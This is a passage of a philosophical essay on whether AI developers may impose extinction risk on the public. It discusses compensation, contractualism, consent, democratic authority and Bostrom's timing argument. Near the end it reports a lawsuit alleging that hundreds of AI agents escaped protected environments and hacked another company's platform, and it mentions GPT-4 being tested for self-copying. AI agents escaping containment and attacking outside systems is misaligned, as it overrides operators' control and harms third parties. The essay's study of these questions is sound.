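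Another answer is that compensating only those who are attacked gives nothing to people who live in fear of an attack that never comes. A man who hears that a neighbour received $2,000 for a broken arm may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he will spend the month afraid. Also, where no payment could make up for an injury, a rule that permits the injury only with compensation in effect forbids it.

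No one could be compensated after extinction. For ordinary risks of death, Nozick considers payments to the victims' estates, and people could sell their claims to these payments in advance to a company. Extinction would leave neither the estates nor the company, so people would have to be paid beforehand for being exposed. Jones uses a value of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American. At that value, compensating for a 5 percent risk of death would cost $500,000 per person, or more than 12 years of average consumption. AI companies might answer that their useful products are a form of payment, but the public never had a chance to negotiate the price.

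Nozick would allow some risky acts without prior consent when that consent is impossible or very costly to obtain, provided the acts do not spread fear. But he finds no principled way to say how small a probability must be before it stops violating anyone's rights. A limit on expected harm does not solve the problem, because his tradition regards even the theft of a penny as a violation. He also notes that a railway may endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette would, if the gun had enough chambers. We permit the railway because it is valuable, so somebody has to judge whether an activity is valuable enough to justify its risk.

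His principle for deciding who should pay when people forbid a dangerous activity fits AI companies better. Almost everyone drives, so a society that bans someone with epilepsy from driving must compensate him for the disadvantage. But if a manufacturer wants to use an unusually dangerous but efficient process, his neighbours may stop him and owe him nothing, because having to earn his living more safely leaves him no worse off than other people. An AI company that had to give up its most profitable but most dangerous project would have a similarly weak claim to compensation.

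### A veto for everyone

A right against every risk, however small, would forbid many everyday activities. Häggström points out that crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. If everyone exposed to that risk had to agree, nobody could cross a street. Hansson describes "a society of stalemates" in which neighbours veto one another's cars and coal fires.

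Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two solutions: a threshold below which a risk violates no right, and a duty to compensate people for every infringement. According to a Stockholm University project on rights against risk, Thomson also thought that avoiding paralysis would require a threshold. Nobody has a convincing method for setting that threshold. This matters less for AI than for cars, because a 5 percent chance of death is far above any threshold needed to let people cross the street without asking permission.

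Hansson keeps the right not to be put at risk but allows good reasons to override it, and he looks for those reasons by revising one rule after another. Under standard risk analysis, a risk is acceptable whenever the total benefits outweigh it, even if one person bears the risk and another gets the benefit. If we require instead that the exposed person benefit more than she risks, we have to ban most traffic, because she gains nothing from strangers' car journeys. But she does gain if everyone, including her, may drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, a woman may live near a factory whose product she never buys and use goods from a factory near someone else's home.

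Even an exchange that benefits everyone can be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore permits exposing a person to a risk only if the exposure is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her ...". Anyone who wants to expose her must justify exposing her in particular, and showing that the risk is worthwhile overall is not enough.

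AI development does not easily meet this condition. Drivers endanger one another, but citizens have no power over an AI executive comparable to the executive's power to endanger them. Nozick discusses Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to impose "normal" risks of death on each other, but a 5 percent chance of extinction is not normal. Giving citizens a fair share of the benefits might make up for the imbalance, but that would depend on taxes, prices and laws that no AI company controls.

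People with different values will also disagree about what is "to her advantage." If the citizen's own values define her advantage, a 5 percent risk is bad for someone whose limit is 2 percent, and Hansson's condition fails for her. If experts define it, they replace her limit with their own. The rule works best where almost everyone would judge the exchange worthwhile, as with driving.

### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

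Contractualists try to give each person's objection its due weight without giving anyone a veto. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. People may object only on their own behalf, and contractualists compare the objections one at a time. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that contractualists would therefore save one woman from a terminal illness rather than spare any number of people a mild headache, because no single headache is as bad as her death.

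Objections are harder to compare when nobody knows who will suffer. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each child with one permanently paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of perfect health and a 0.1 percent chance of death.

If we judge by who ends up harmed (the "ex post" approach), we should choose the vaccine that paralyses a leg. The other would kill about 1,000 children, each of whom would have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. If we judge by each child's prospects beforehand ("ex ante"), we should choose the risky vaccine. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to every child and the other only 8. Frick (2015) defends this answer in *Contractualism and social risk*. Anyone choosing for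 a single child would take the risky vaccine, and the same reasoning holds for each of the million. Scanlon at first judged by results but later changed his position, crediting Frick's argument.

Rüger objects with a case about 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either shoot the person in the one weak box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, who will survive with disfiguring injuries. If we can see who is in the weak box, under contractualism we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are worth about 9.6 on the same scale if one of them is killed, and 9.5 if 25 are injured. Frick's approach would then favour the killing, but it is hard to see why being unable to see who is in the weak box should make such a difference.

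Judging by results is also a problem, because almost any large public project will kill somebody. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they look at actual outcomes, they struggle to justify most public policy, but if they look only at expected outcomes, they come close to the cost-benefit analysis they wanted to avoid.

Suppose a new AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone and will otherwise make everyone 20 times richer. Judged by each person's prospects, the AI looks acceptable to all three people in the earlier example who started with average consumption and differed only in γ. Even the person with a γ of 3 would accept a risk of up to 8 percent. The developers could tell each of the three that building it was in that person's interest.

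Judging by results is harder here than in the vaccine case. If each person independently faced a 5 percent chance of death, about 400 million people would almost certainly die, and each would have a stronger complaint than anyone who had merely missed the chance to be richer. With extinction, either all 8 billion people die or none do. A contractualist who considers only the fatal outcome must reject the AI, along with nearly everything else that could conceivably kill someone. Discounting the complaint because it has only a 5 percent chance of arising avoids this, but it means judging by prospects again. The choice between judging by results and judging by prospects therefore matters less for extinction than for disasters that would kill only some people, such as a pandemic.

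In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. Everyone would then have some complaint even if the AI turned out to be safe.

The favourable verdict on prospects also depends on the attitudes to risk we assume. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that both contractualist approaches she examines ignore how much these attitudes vary, so some people could reasonably reject the limits those approaches set. If the person with γ at 3 also gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as Buchak's theory allows, her limit falls to about 4 percent and the AI becomes a bad bet for her.

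Contractualists must still compare her objection with the objections to refusing. On the scale of the earlier example, she loses about 0.13 from going ahead. Someone with γ at 2 who consumes half the average loses about 1.6 from refusing, and a person dying of a disease that AI might cure could lose more. If these numbers are comparable between people, which is doubtful, contractualism may permit the AI despite her objection. Contractualism therefore prevents a crowd with trivial complaints from outvoting an individual, but it doesn't guarantee that others will ask before risking that person's life.

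Contractualists also disagree about what the 5 percent means. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues for discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by our uncertainty. If current methods in fact cannot control a superhuman AI, the 5 percent reflects only our ignorance, and everyone's complaint against dying would count in full. But nobody could apply that rule before knowing whether the AI was lethal. Thomson's view has the same difficulty with the 1945 test.

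### Consent that nobody gave

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change, is perhaps the closest comparison in the literature for Häggström, because it too would affect almost everyone. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* explains why explicit consent to it is so hard to obtain. Nobody can ask everyone affected, and future generations do not yet exist. Its effects are poorly understood, so it is unclear what informed agreement would mean. Agreement is also hardly voluntary when people cannot opt out, as they could not if particles were spread through the upper atmosphere. These difficulties all apply to AI, where people would also need to know whether they were agreeing to a risk of 1 percent or 20 percent.

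One substitute is hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under suitable conditions. John Rawls asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Hansson replies that these people need not share a rule for handling risk. Rawls expects them to guard against the worst outcome, while the economist John Harsanyi expects them to maximise expected utility. If extinction is the worst outcome, people who reason as Rawls expects would refuse the 5 percent gamble, but people who reason as Harsanyi expects could accept it. The amount of risk that hypothetical consent allows therefore depends largely on how the theorist describes the people choosing.

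Wong adds that it is unclear why an agreement nobody made should bind anyone. If it binds people because the imagined conditions are fair, we could appeal to fairness directly and leave consent out. Fairness may not settle the matter either, because geoengineering could change the conditions of human life, and people disagree deeply about what a good life is. AI could change those conditions at least as much. An argument that the public would accept the risk if it thought more clearly may still be good, but it should be used to persuade people, who remain free to say no.

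Another substitute is implied consent, which Wong describes as inferring agreement from what people do in similar situations or from what they buy. Using AI products is weak evidence that a person accepts the danger of AI, although it is something the person actually does, and subscriptions help pay for the next model. Someone who never uses these products runs the same risk of extinction as a frequent user, so people cannot opt out by not using them. One customer's refusal would not noticeably slow the industry either. A user may also want help with a letter today but strongly oppose the system the company plans to build in three years.

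Inferring consent from the other risks people accept is no safer. Wong doubts that the values people show in markets apply to other parts of life or stay the same over time, and he thinks geoengineering is too uncertain to compare with a familiar risk. He also warns that this method favours technocracy, because experts would infer the public's consent from their own measurements. Jones's thresholds would be open to this objection if anyone treated them as permission, because they start from what Americans pay to reduce small risks to themselves, and people aren't considering human extinction when they make purchases such as a safer car.

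### From every person to a solid majority

Häggström at first finds it plausible that Altman may not risk Häggström's life without his informed consent, but he gives up this standard because giving every person a veto would stop the technological progress that has created so much wealth. A weaker rule would leave some people exposed without their agreement. He cites a later paper in which Hansson declines to call such an arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström instead asks for democratically legitimate collective consent from an electorate that understands the danger. He thinks AI companies need this consent even if they avoid catastrophe, because success would also transform work and every other part of society.

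In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to recent papers by Bostrom and Amodei, Häggström asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a blanket prohibition, which he says even he might find "a bit much". He criticizes Bostrom for recommending speed without mentioning consent, and fears that Amodei has the kind of personality that might lead someone to launch a superintelligence without asking everyone else.

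This is a larger retreat than Häggström acknowledges. He still speaks of informed consent, but he now wants a majority's authorisation. If two thirds of the world's 8 billion people agreed, about 2.7 billion would still face a risk they had not accepted. The objection that no one has the right to gamble with another person's life applies to 5 billion voters as much as to one executive.

There is still a good reason to accept the change. Humanity as a whole either takes the risk or does not, so one objector with a veto would decide for billions of people who want what AI could bring. People who turn AI down this year can accept it later, but nobody can reverse an extinction, which is a reason to demand more than a bare majority before going ahead. Häggström does not say how much more.

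Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer have made a similar move on geoengineering research. Wong reports that they once wanted informed consent and now look to political legitimacy. They would accept a decision by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Wong thinks the kind of consent people demand depends on the political order they favour. Supporters of participatory democracy tend to want explicit agreement, while people who trust elected representatives may settle for institutions that citizens would have reason to accept. No institution yet represents everyone affected by AI.

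Some writers would go further and let an emergency override a refusal. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute, given the worsening climate crisis and the slow response to it. Anyone making a similar case for AI would have to identify a danger that AI could remove and show that waiting for agreement would be worse than going ahead without it. Even then, the companies that stand to profit from AI should not decide whether the emergency exists.

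## The view that the public's values should decide, through democratic institutions

Häggström asks for a solid majority's consent because he cannot ask for everyone's, so he owes an explanation to the people who lose the vote. Suppose an electorate approves an AI system with a 10 percent risk of extinction, and a citizen who would accept at most 2 percent votes against it. He bears a risk he refused, just as he would if an executive had built the system without asking anyone. Supporters of democracy have to explain why he should accept the risk when a majority imposes it but not when an executive does.

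Supporters of this view begin with the fact that people cannot each have their own outcome. People who disagree about religion can worship in different buildings, but they will all live or die with the same AI, so some people's view of the acceptable risk must override other people's. In a simple majority vote among people who accept the 10 percent estimate, the system goes ahead only if more than half of them have limits above 10 percent. The executive, whose limit is 33 percent, and the citizen, whose limit is 2 percent, each get one vote.

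### Why the losers should accept the result

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) imagines a citizen who has heard the arguments for a decision and still, not unreasonably, rejects it. She can ask why those people made the decision and not her, and why their procedure gave no extra weight to those who agreed with her. An elected legislature can answer both complaints fairly. She helped choose its members on the same terms as everyone else. Millions of others could make the same complaint about weight, and majority voting gives her opinion as much weight as it can have if theirs are to have the same.

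Waldron cites Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, in a choice between two options, only majority rule treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie. (With three or more options, Arrow's theorem raises problems for every voting rule.) Häggström's requirement of a solid majority does not treat both options alike, because it makes refusing easier than going ahead. He needs a separate reason for that, and the irreversibility of extinction provides one.

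Thomas Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that a ruler's good intentions cannot replace a vote. He thinks a society must treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see, a principle he calls public equality. An unelected ruler may sincerely weigh everyone's interests, but people who disagree with the ruler about justice cannot see that. When everyone has an equal vote, even those who hate the outcome can see that they were treated as equals. Giving everyone a say also helps to correct for bias. An executive who has spent twenty years building AI, for example, will probably see its promise more vividly than the harm to a translator who loses her job, and may misjudge both in good faith.

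Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, defends the related view that people should obey democratic laws they dislike because, by disobeying, they would fail to respect the equality of those who made the laws with them. On this view, company leaders who defied a democratic ban on superintelligence because they trusted their own values would wrong their fellow citizens, even if their values were better.

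Christiano thinks democracy is especially suitable where people have roughly equal stakes. His main example is a "common world," in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are tied to everyone else's, as in most modern states. The danger of extinction gives all of humanity something like equal stakes in one decision, since everyone has a life to lose. The possible gains are less equal, since a person with a fatal illness may need AI's medical discoveries within two years, while a healthy twenty-year-old can wait.

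Waldron also recognises a limit to majority rule, which he credits to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The passengers of an overloaded lifeboat may vote on a general rule for choosing who goes overboard, such as drawing straws or sending the oldest, but not on which person goes. A vote to accept a risk of extinction singles out no one, so it is closer to a vote on whether to row for shore through a storm. But if a new AI threatened only the people of one region, a majority living elsewhere could not fairly decide by vote whether to accept the risk.

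### The values of the people who study extinction

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a democratic complaint against their own field. They were working at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote the first version of *Democratising Risk* in 2021. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field since Bostrom founded it in the early 2000s, and that it combines three beliefs:

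- **Transhumanism:** there is value in exploring forms of life beyond the human, such as enhanced people or digital minds, which could have longer and richer lives than ours.
- **Total utilitarianism:** the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it and whenever they live.
- **Strong longtermism:** in some situations people ought to choose whatever they expect to be best for the far future.

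Together these beliefs make the future enormously more important than the present. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives. The beliefs also affect what counts as a disaster. In one of Bostrom's definitions, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches lasting "technological maturity", meaning the greatest possible economic productivity and control over nature. A billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without major technical progress would then be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

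Under this definition, giving up AI for good could itself be a catastrophe, so anyone who accepts it has a reason most people lack to keep developing AI. Cremer and Kemp see signs of such reasoning in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord considers AI the largest source of existential risk in the next hundred years, yet he recommends research on making advanced AI safe instead of delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. Cremer and Kemp suspect that he either assumes nobody can stop the technology or wants its benefits. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take time for a "Long Reflection" on what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot tell which dangers to remove without some idea of what they are trying to protect.

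Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the approach is unrepresentative is fairly thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, only some of whom are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The first survey covers only philosophers, and the second shows who joins the association but not how many other people would share its members' hopes. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that researchers know little about what the world's population wants from the far future. They are probably right that few people hold all three beliefs, though caution about AI does not depend on any of them.

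They argue that when nobody can be sure which moral theory is right, it is dangerous to let one small group's theory determine which risks everyone takes. They don't claim that an unusual view must be false. The group also has influence well beyond universities. They report that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by a co-founder of Facebook and his wife, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk.

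Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the probability of catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They also want researchers to state their moral assumptions, learn from fields such as climate science and disaster planning, and recruit people with different values and backgrounds. Most importantly, they want researchers to submit their policy proposals to citizens' assemblies and wait for the approval of ordinary people, who will bear the risk.

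Cremer and Kemp expect democratic control to prevent some terrible decisions. A theory that multiplies tiny probabilities by astronomical numbers of lives could imply that we should sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the chance of an intergalactic utopia. Cremer and Kemp think it almost inconceivable that a varied group of citizens would agree. They add that democracies prevent famines and go to war less, and that there is little public support for using nuclear weapons. This evidence concerns dangers that voters already understand, so it is only moderately reassuring about AI. They also note that many people consider the public far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Public control would probably reduce the risk society takes, which is an improvement only if society now takes too much.

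In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and his co-authors Howard and Narayanan (2023) extended the democratic demand from the study of AI risk to the technology itself. Writing in May 2023, on the day industry leaders and researchers signed the public statement on extinction, they objected that the public should decide more than the rules for a "god-like AI". They wanted to ask whether a democratic majority anywhere favours creating such systems at all. They also doubted that extinction was an urgent danger, which shows that people can demand a vote on superintelligence without accepting any particular estimate of the risk.

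### Which public should decide

A vote cannot settle who may vote, because somebody must first decide who takes part in it. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. According to Arrhenius, they wrote very little about it before Robert Dahl and Frederick Whelan did. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, lists three main answers. A say could belong to everyone affected by a decision, to everyone subject to its rules, or to people who share a nationality or culture.

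The first answer is the all-affected principle. As Fung and Gray state it, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Current practice is very different, since a state's citizens elect its government no matter how far its actions reach. The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, argues that there were once good reasons for basing electorates on territory. People who live near one another tend to deal with each other more often, more deeply, on more matters and with greater certainty than people who live far apart, so they have more need of common rules. But distance was only a rough guide to how people dealt with each other, and never mattered morally in itself.

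Goodin imagines a world in which natural barriers keep people from dealing closely with anyone more than 1,000 miles away, and compares it to Japan just before Commodore Perry's American ships arrived in the 1850s. If nothing decided in Japan affected foreigners, and Japanese law applied to nobody abroad, only people in Japan would have a claim to vote there. Trade, war and communication have ended that isolation. States even apply their own criminal law to foreigners abroad, for example to people who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism. Goodin therefore concludes that distant people can have a claim to vote, whether the vote belongs to everyone a decision affects (the all-affected principle) or to everyone the law binds.

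The choice between these rules matters for AI. An American law that permits a company to build a dangerous system does not bind a farmer in Kenya, so he may have no claim under a rule that gives a say only to those who must obey the law. But he would die along with the Americans if the system caused human extinction, and the all-affected principle therefore gives him a say. Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's population, so even if all of them voted to accept a 5 percent risk of extinction, the other 96 percent would not have authorised it. American voters can give their government the right to risk American lives, but not the farmer's, because they have no right to risk his life themselves.

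Taken strictly, the same principle also gives the farmer a say in a decision to stop, since AI might cure his child's disease and an American ban could delay the cure. But it is easier to justify one country refusing to build a dangerous system than one country permitting it, because a refusal doesn't expose foreigners to a new danger and leaves them free to develop the technology themselves. This difference shrinks if a ban would merely hand the lead to a more reckless country. The principle also seems to include future people and perhaps AI systems, none of whom can vote.

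A worldwide vote is unrealistic. Christiano hopes for a global political community eventually, but for now he would give foreigners a say through negotiation between states, provided that governments represent their citizens and stronger states do not take unfair advantage of weaker ones. Cremer and Kemp give an example of what such negotiation can achieve. After American forces tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, states agreed in 1976 on a convention banning hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. A comparable treaty on AI would be harder to agree and to keep, because AI promises far greater economic benefits than weather weapons did.

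Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, observes that individual countries gave everyone the vote late in their history, long after they had limited the sovereign's arbitrary power and made the sovereign answer to others. By analogy, governments could limit what an AI company may do on its own authority, and require it to answer to people in other countries, long before anyone organises a world election.

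### Ignorance, lasting minorities and polls

Most voters know little about machine learning, and some philosophers favour epistocracy, which would give more power to people who know more. A reply to Christiano on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) grants that all citizens have equal basic rights and that governments should not favour some people's interests, but argues that citizens' political judgement need not be equally good. It therefore treats the choice between democracy and epistocracy as a practical one, to be settled by which produces more justice.

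Some democrats answer that a crowd can be wiser than its members. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than a single voter, and its reliability increases as the group grows. If each voter has a 51 percent chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters will be right about 74 percent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98 percent. But if each voter has only a 49 percent chance, the larger group will be wrong about 98 percent of the time. Voters who follow the same few news sources are also far from independent. Nobody knows whether voters are more likely to be right than wrong about the danger of AI, so Condorcet's theorem provides little support here.

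Cremer and Kemp rely on a different result, from Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in theory and in computer models that a varied group of problem-solvers can do better than a less varied one whose members are individually more accurate. This is a good reason to bring different kinds of people into research on AI risk. It helps less with disagreements about values, because the people involved disagree about what would count as a solution.

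A better reply is that voters and experts can do different jobs. Someone who knows how to train a neural network doesn't necessarily know how many extra years of life would justify a 2 percent chance of death. The public could set the acceptable level of risk while experts estimate the actual risk. If voters chose a limit of 2 percent and experts estimated the risk at 10 percent, the project would have to wait. Voters wouldn't need to understand how the experts reached their estimate.

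This works less well when experts disagree, as they do about AI. Whoever chooses between an expert who puts the risk at 1 percent and one who puts it at 20 percent has in effect made the decision. Many of the best-informed people also work for AI companies or own shares in them. Estimates can contain value judgments too. Ord's figure of one in six for this century is a probability of existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp complain that the press has repeatedly reported it as the chance of human extinction. A legislature would need to choose advisers with different views and interests, and to specify which outcome they should estimate.

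Majorities can also oppress people. Waldron distinguishes people who lose a vote from people whose rights or interests the decision harms. Someone who loses a vote has not suffered tyranny just by losing, and may even be wrong about their own rights. The danger is greatest when the same people lose the vote and are harmed by the decision, as when white legislators vote for white privilege and outvote black legislators.

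Christiano goes further, arguing that if some group almost never gets its way, its members have no real means of influencing the law, and the majority's decisions lose their authority. He suggests giving such a group partial self-government or strong rights of consultation. Self-government can protect a group's language or schools, but it can't protect the group from human extinction. On AI, the group that is always outvoted might be very cautious people or, if the majority is cautious, seriously ill people. Consultation would at least oblige the majority to hear them, and the majority could offer the ill something else, such as more money for medical research that carries no comparable danger.

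None of this supports letting company executives decide. As Christiano remarks, if a majority might violate a minority's rights, it is hard to see how giving power to an even smaller minority would reliably prevent this. He also cites evidence that robust democracies protect basic rights better than authoritarian states do.

Opinion polls are a weaker basis for a decision than elections. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a September 2026 poll in which voters of both American parties agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress whom the AI industry had opposed, so its sponsor had an interest in that answer. The 1,502 registered voters also ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. People answering a poll need not hear opposing arguments,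 give up anything else they want or take responsibility for the result. Their answers can also depend heavily on the wording, as Cremer and Kemp note about surveys on human extinction. A poll can be good evidence against a company's claim to have the public's support, but it doesn't authorise anyone to act.

Waldron's example of what a legislature can add is the British House of Commons' 1966 debate on a bill to liberalise abortion law. Members disagreed about who counts as a person and when a life may end, and the parties let them speak and vote as they saw fit. The main debate fills about a hundred pages of the official record. The supporters won, and even members who opposed the bill praised how respectfully others had listened to them. A debate on superintelligence would involve more technical uncertainty, but the Commons' disagreement about values was at least as deep.

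### What the American public has authorised

AI companies still largely decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release. According to the system card for GPT-4, OpenAI gave an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, early access to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, but OpenAI decided whether to release it. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that President Trump has so far encouraged companies to police themselves, though he is open to more safeguards, and that Congress has not regulated the technology. If Waldron's citizen asked why company executives should decide, they could point to their expertise and the money they have invested, but neither gives her a say in the decision.

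A company might answer that elected legislators could have banned its work and chose not to. Waldron rejects a similar defence of judges, that failing to amend a bill of rights amounts to silent approval of how the courts interpret it. He replies that this makes the judges' decision the default without justifying it. The company's answer likewise makes going ahead the default when Congress does nothing, and someone who thinks the risk requires permission will ask why.

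The White House has begun to introduce some checks. On 29 September 2026 Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

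An elected president negotiated the accord, which gives it more democratic standing than a company's own policy. It also resembles the early limits on rulers that Goodin describes. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the accord is voluntary, which makes it weaker than a law. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures but cannot decide for the public whether a 2 percent risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

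On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July. The plaintiffs allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. They rely on a California law against unfair business practices and, according to Swenson, on the companies' own warnings that AI could someday destroy humanity.

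Waldron objects to courts overruling legislatures on disputed questions of rights. His objection does not apply directly here, because these plaintiffs want a judge to enforce a law that California's legislature passed. But that law has no provisions specific to superintelligence, so a judge who halted the whole industry would have to make much of the decision alone. A temporary halt would be easier to defend than a permanent one, because it would give legislators time to decide.

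In September, plaintiffs in another lawsuit made the opposite complaint. They accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). If both suits succeeded, the companies could be in the wrong both for going ahead and for agreeing with each other to slow down. Legislators could remove that conflict by stating when companies may, or must, slow down together.

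The November midterm elections gave Democrats control of Congress, and Swenson reports that they stress the need to regulate AI. From January 2027 they will have a clear right to propose and pass such laws, though they will need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. But no national ballot asked voters how much risk of extinction they would accept, and people may have voted for Democrats because of prices, immigration or Trump. Transformer's analysis *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The new majority therefore has authority to decide on AI, but voters have not told it how much risk to allow, and it has no mandate from anyone outside the United States.

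### Asking people directly

AI companies have occasionally asked the public for its views. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write principles for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues describe the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The organisers sought a sample that reflected the country's mix of ages, incomes and regions. Participants could propose rules and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

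Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the principles that emerged. It showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own principles and performed about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic also used one of the principles, about respecting disability rights, in training Claude 3. But the company chose the topic, the participants and what to do with the results, and everyone who took part lived in the United States.

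Citizens' assemblies can take on larger questions. Cremer and Kemp cite assemblies on climate change that recommended broad policy changes, including laws against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of the natural environment. They also report that citizens often become more concerned and more willing to act after studying a subject closely. Such assemblies usually advise governments, which can ignore their recommendations.

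Anthropic's exercise did not address the question Lazar and colleagues had asked earlier that year, because it assumed the company would build the chatbot. An assembly that did address it would need to hear from experts who disagree about the danger and from people who hope for very different things from AI. Its members could then say what chance of catastrophe, if any, they would accept for particular benefits. A legislature would have to turn the result into law before it could bind a company, and the farmer in Kenya would be represented only if his government also had a part in the decision.

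## The view that living people stand to gain from the risk

If an assembly or a legislature votes to wait for safer AI, some people lose much more than others. A woman with advanced cancer may die before it arrives, and she could fairly say that waiting risks her life too.

Bostrom (2026) develops this thought at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In 2003, he argued that for the sake of future generations, even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In the new paper, he takes a person-affecting view, considering only what would be best for people now alive. He also sets aside what he calls arcane matters, such as infinite ethics and the moral status of digital minds.

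About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. Humanity is like a patient whose chance of dying on any one day is small but who will probably be dead within months without surgery. The surgery might kill the patient at once or give them many healthy years. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how much the patient values those years and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

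### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

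(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. This is the earlier formula for the acceptable-risk threshold, with years of life in place of utility. In its general form it also allows for a change in how good life is:

threshold = 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the threshold would be 67 percent.

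In later comments on the paper, Bostrom said that the 97 percent figure shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. The figure also depends on counting a year in the distant future as much as next year. Discounting future years by 3 percent annually, his middle setting, lowers the threshold from 97 to 44 percent.

People may also value extra years less as they get more of them. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin-flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. To allow for this, he uses a curve from health economics in which the value of a lifespan rises with its length to the power of 0.74. Without discounting, the curve lowers the threshold only to 93 percent. But someone whose preferences fit this curve would accept a 40 percent risk of immediate death to double their remaining years, which seems reckless.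 For someone who would accept only a 10 percent risk for a doubling, a curve of the same type gives a threshold of about 42 percent for the 1,400 years. Nobody has had to choose between lifespans of that length, so we can learn little from ordinary medical decisions about which curve is right.

All these thresholds are still far above Aaronson's 2 percent, and above most of those that Jones's models derive from wealth alone.

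### How long to wait

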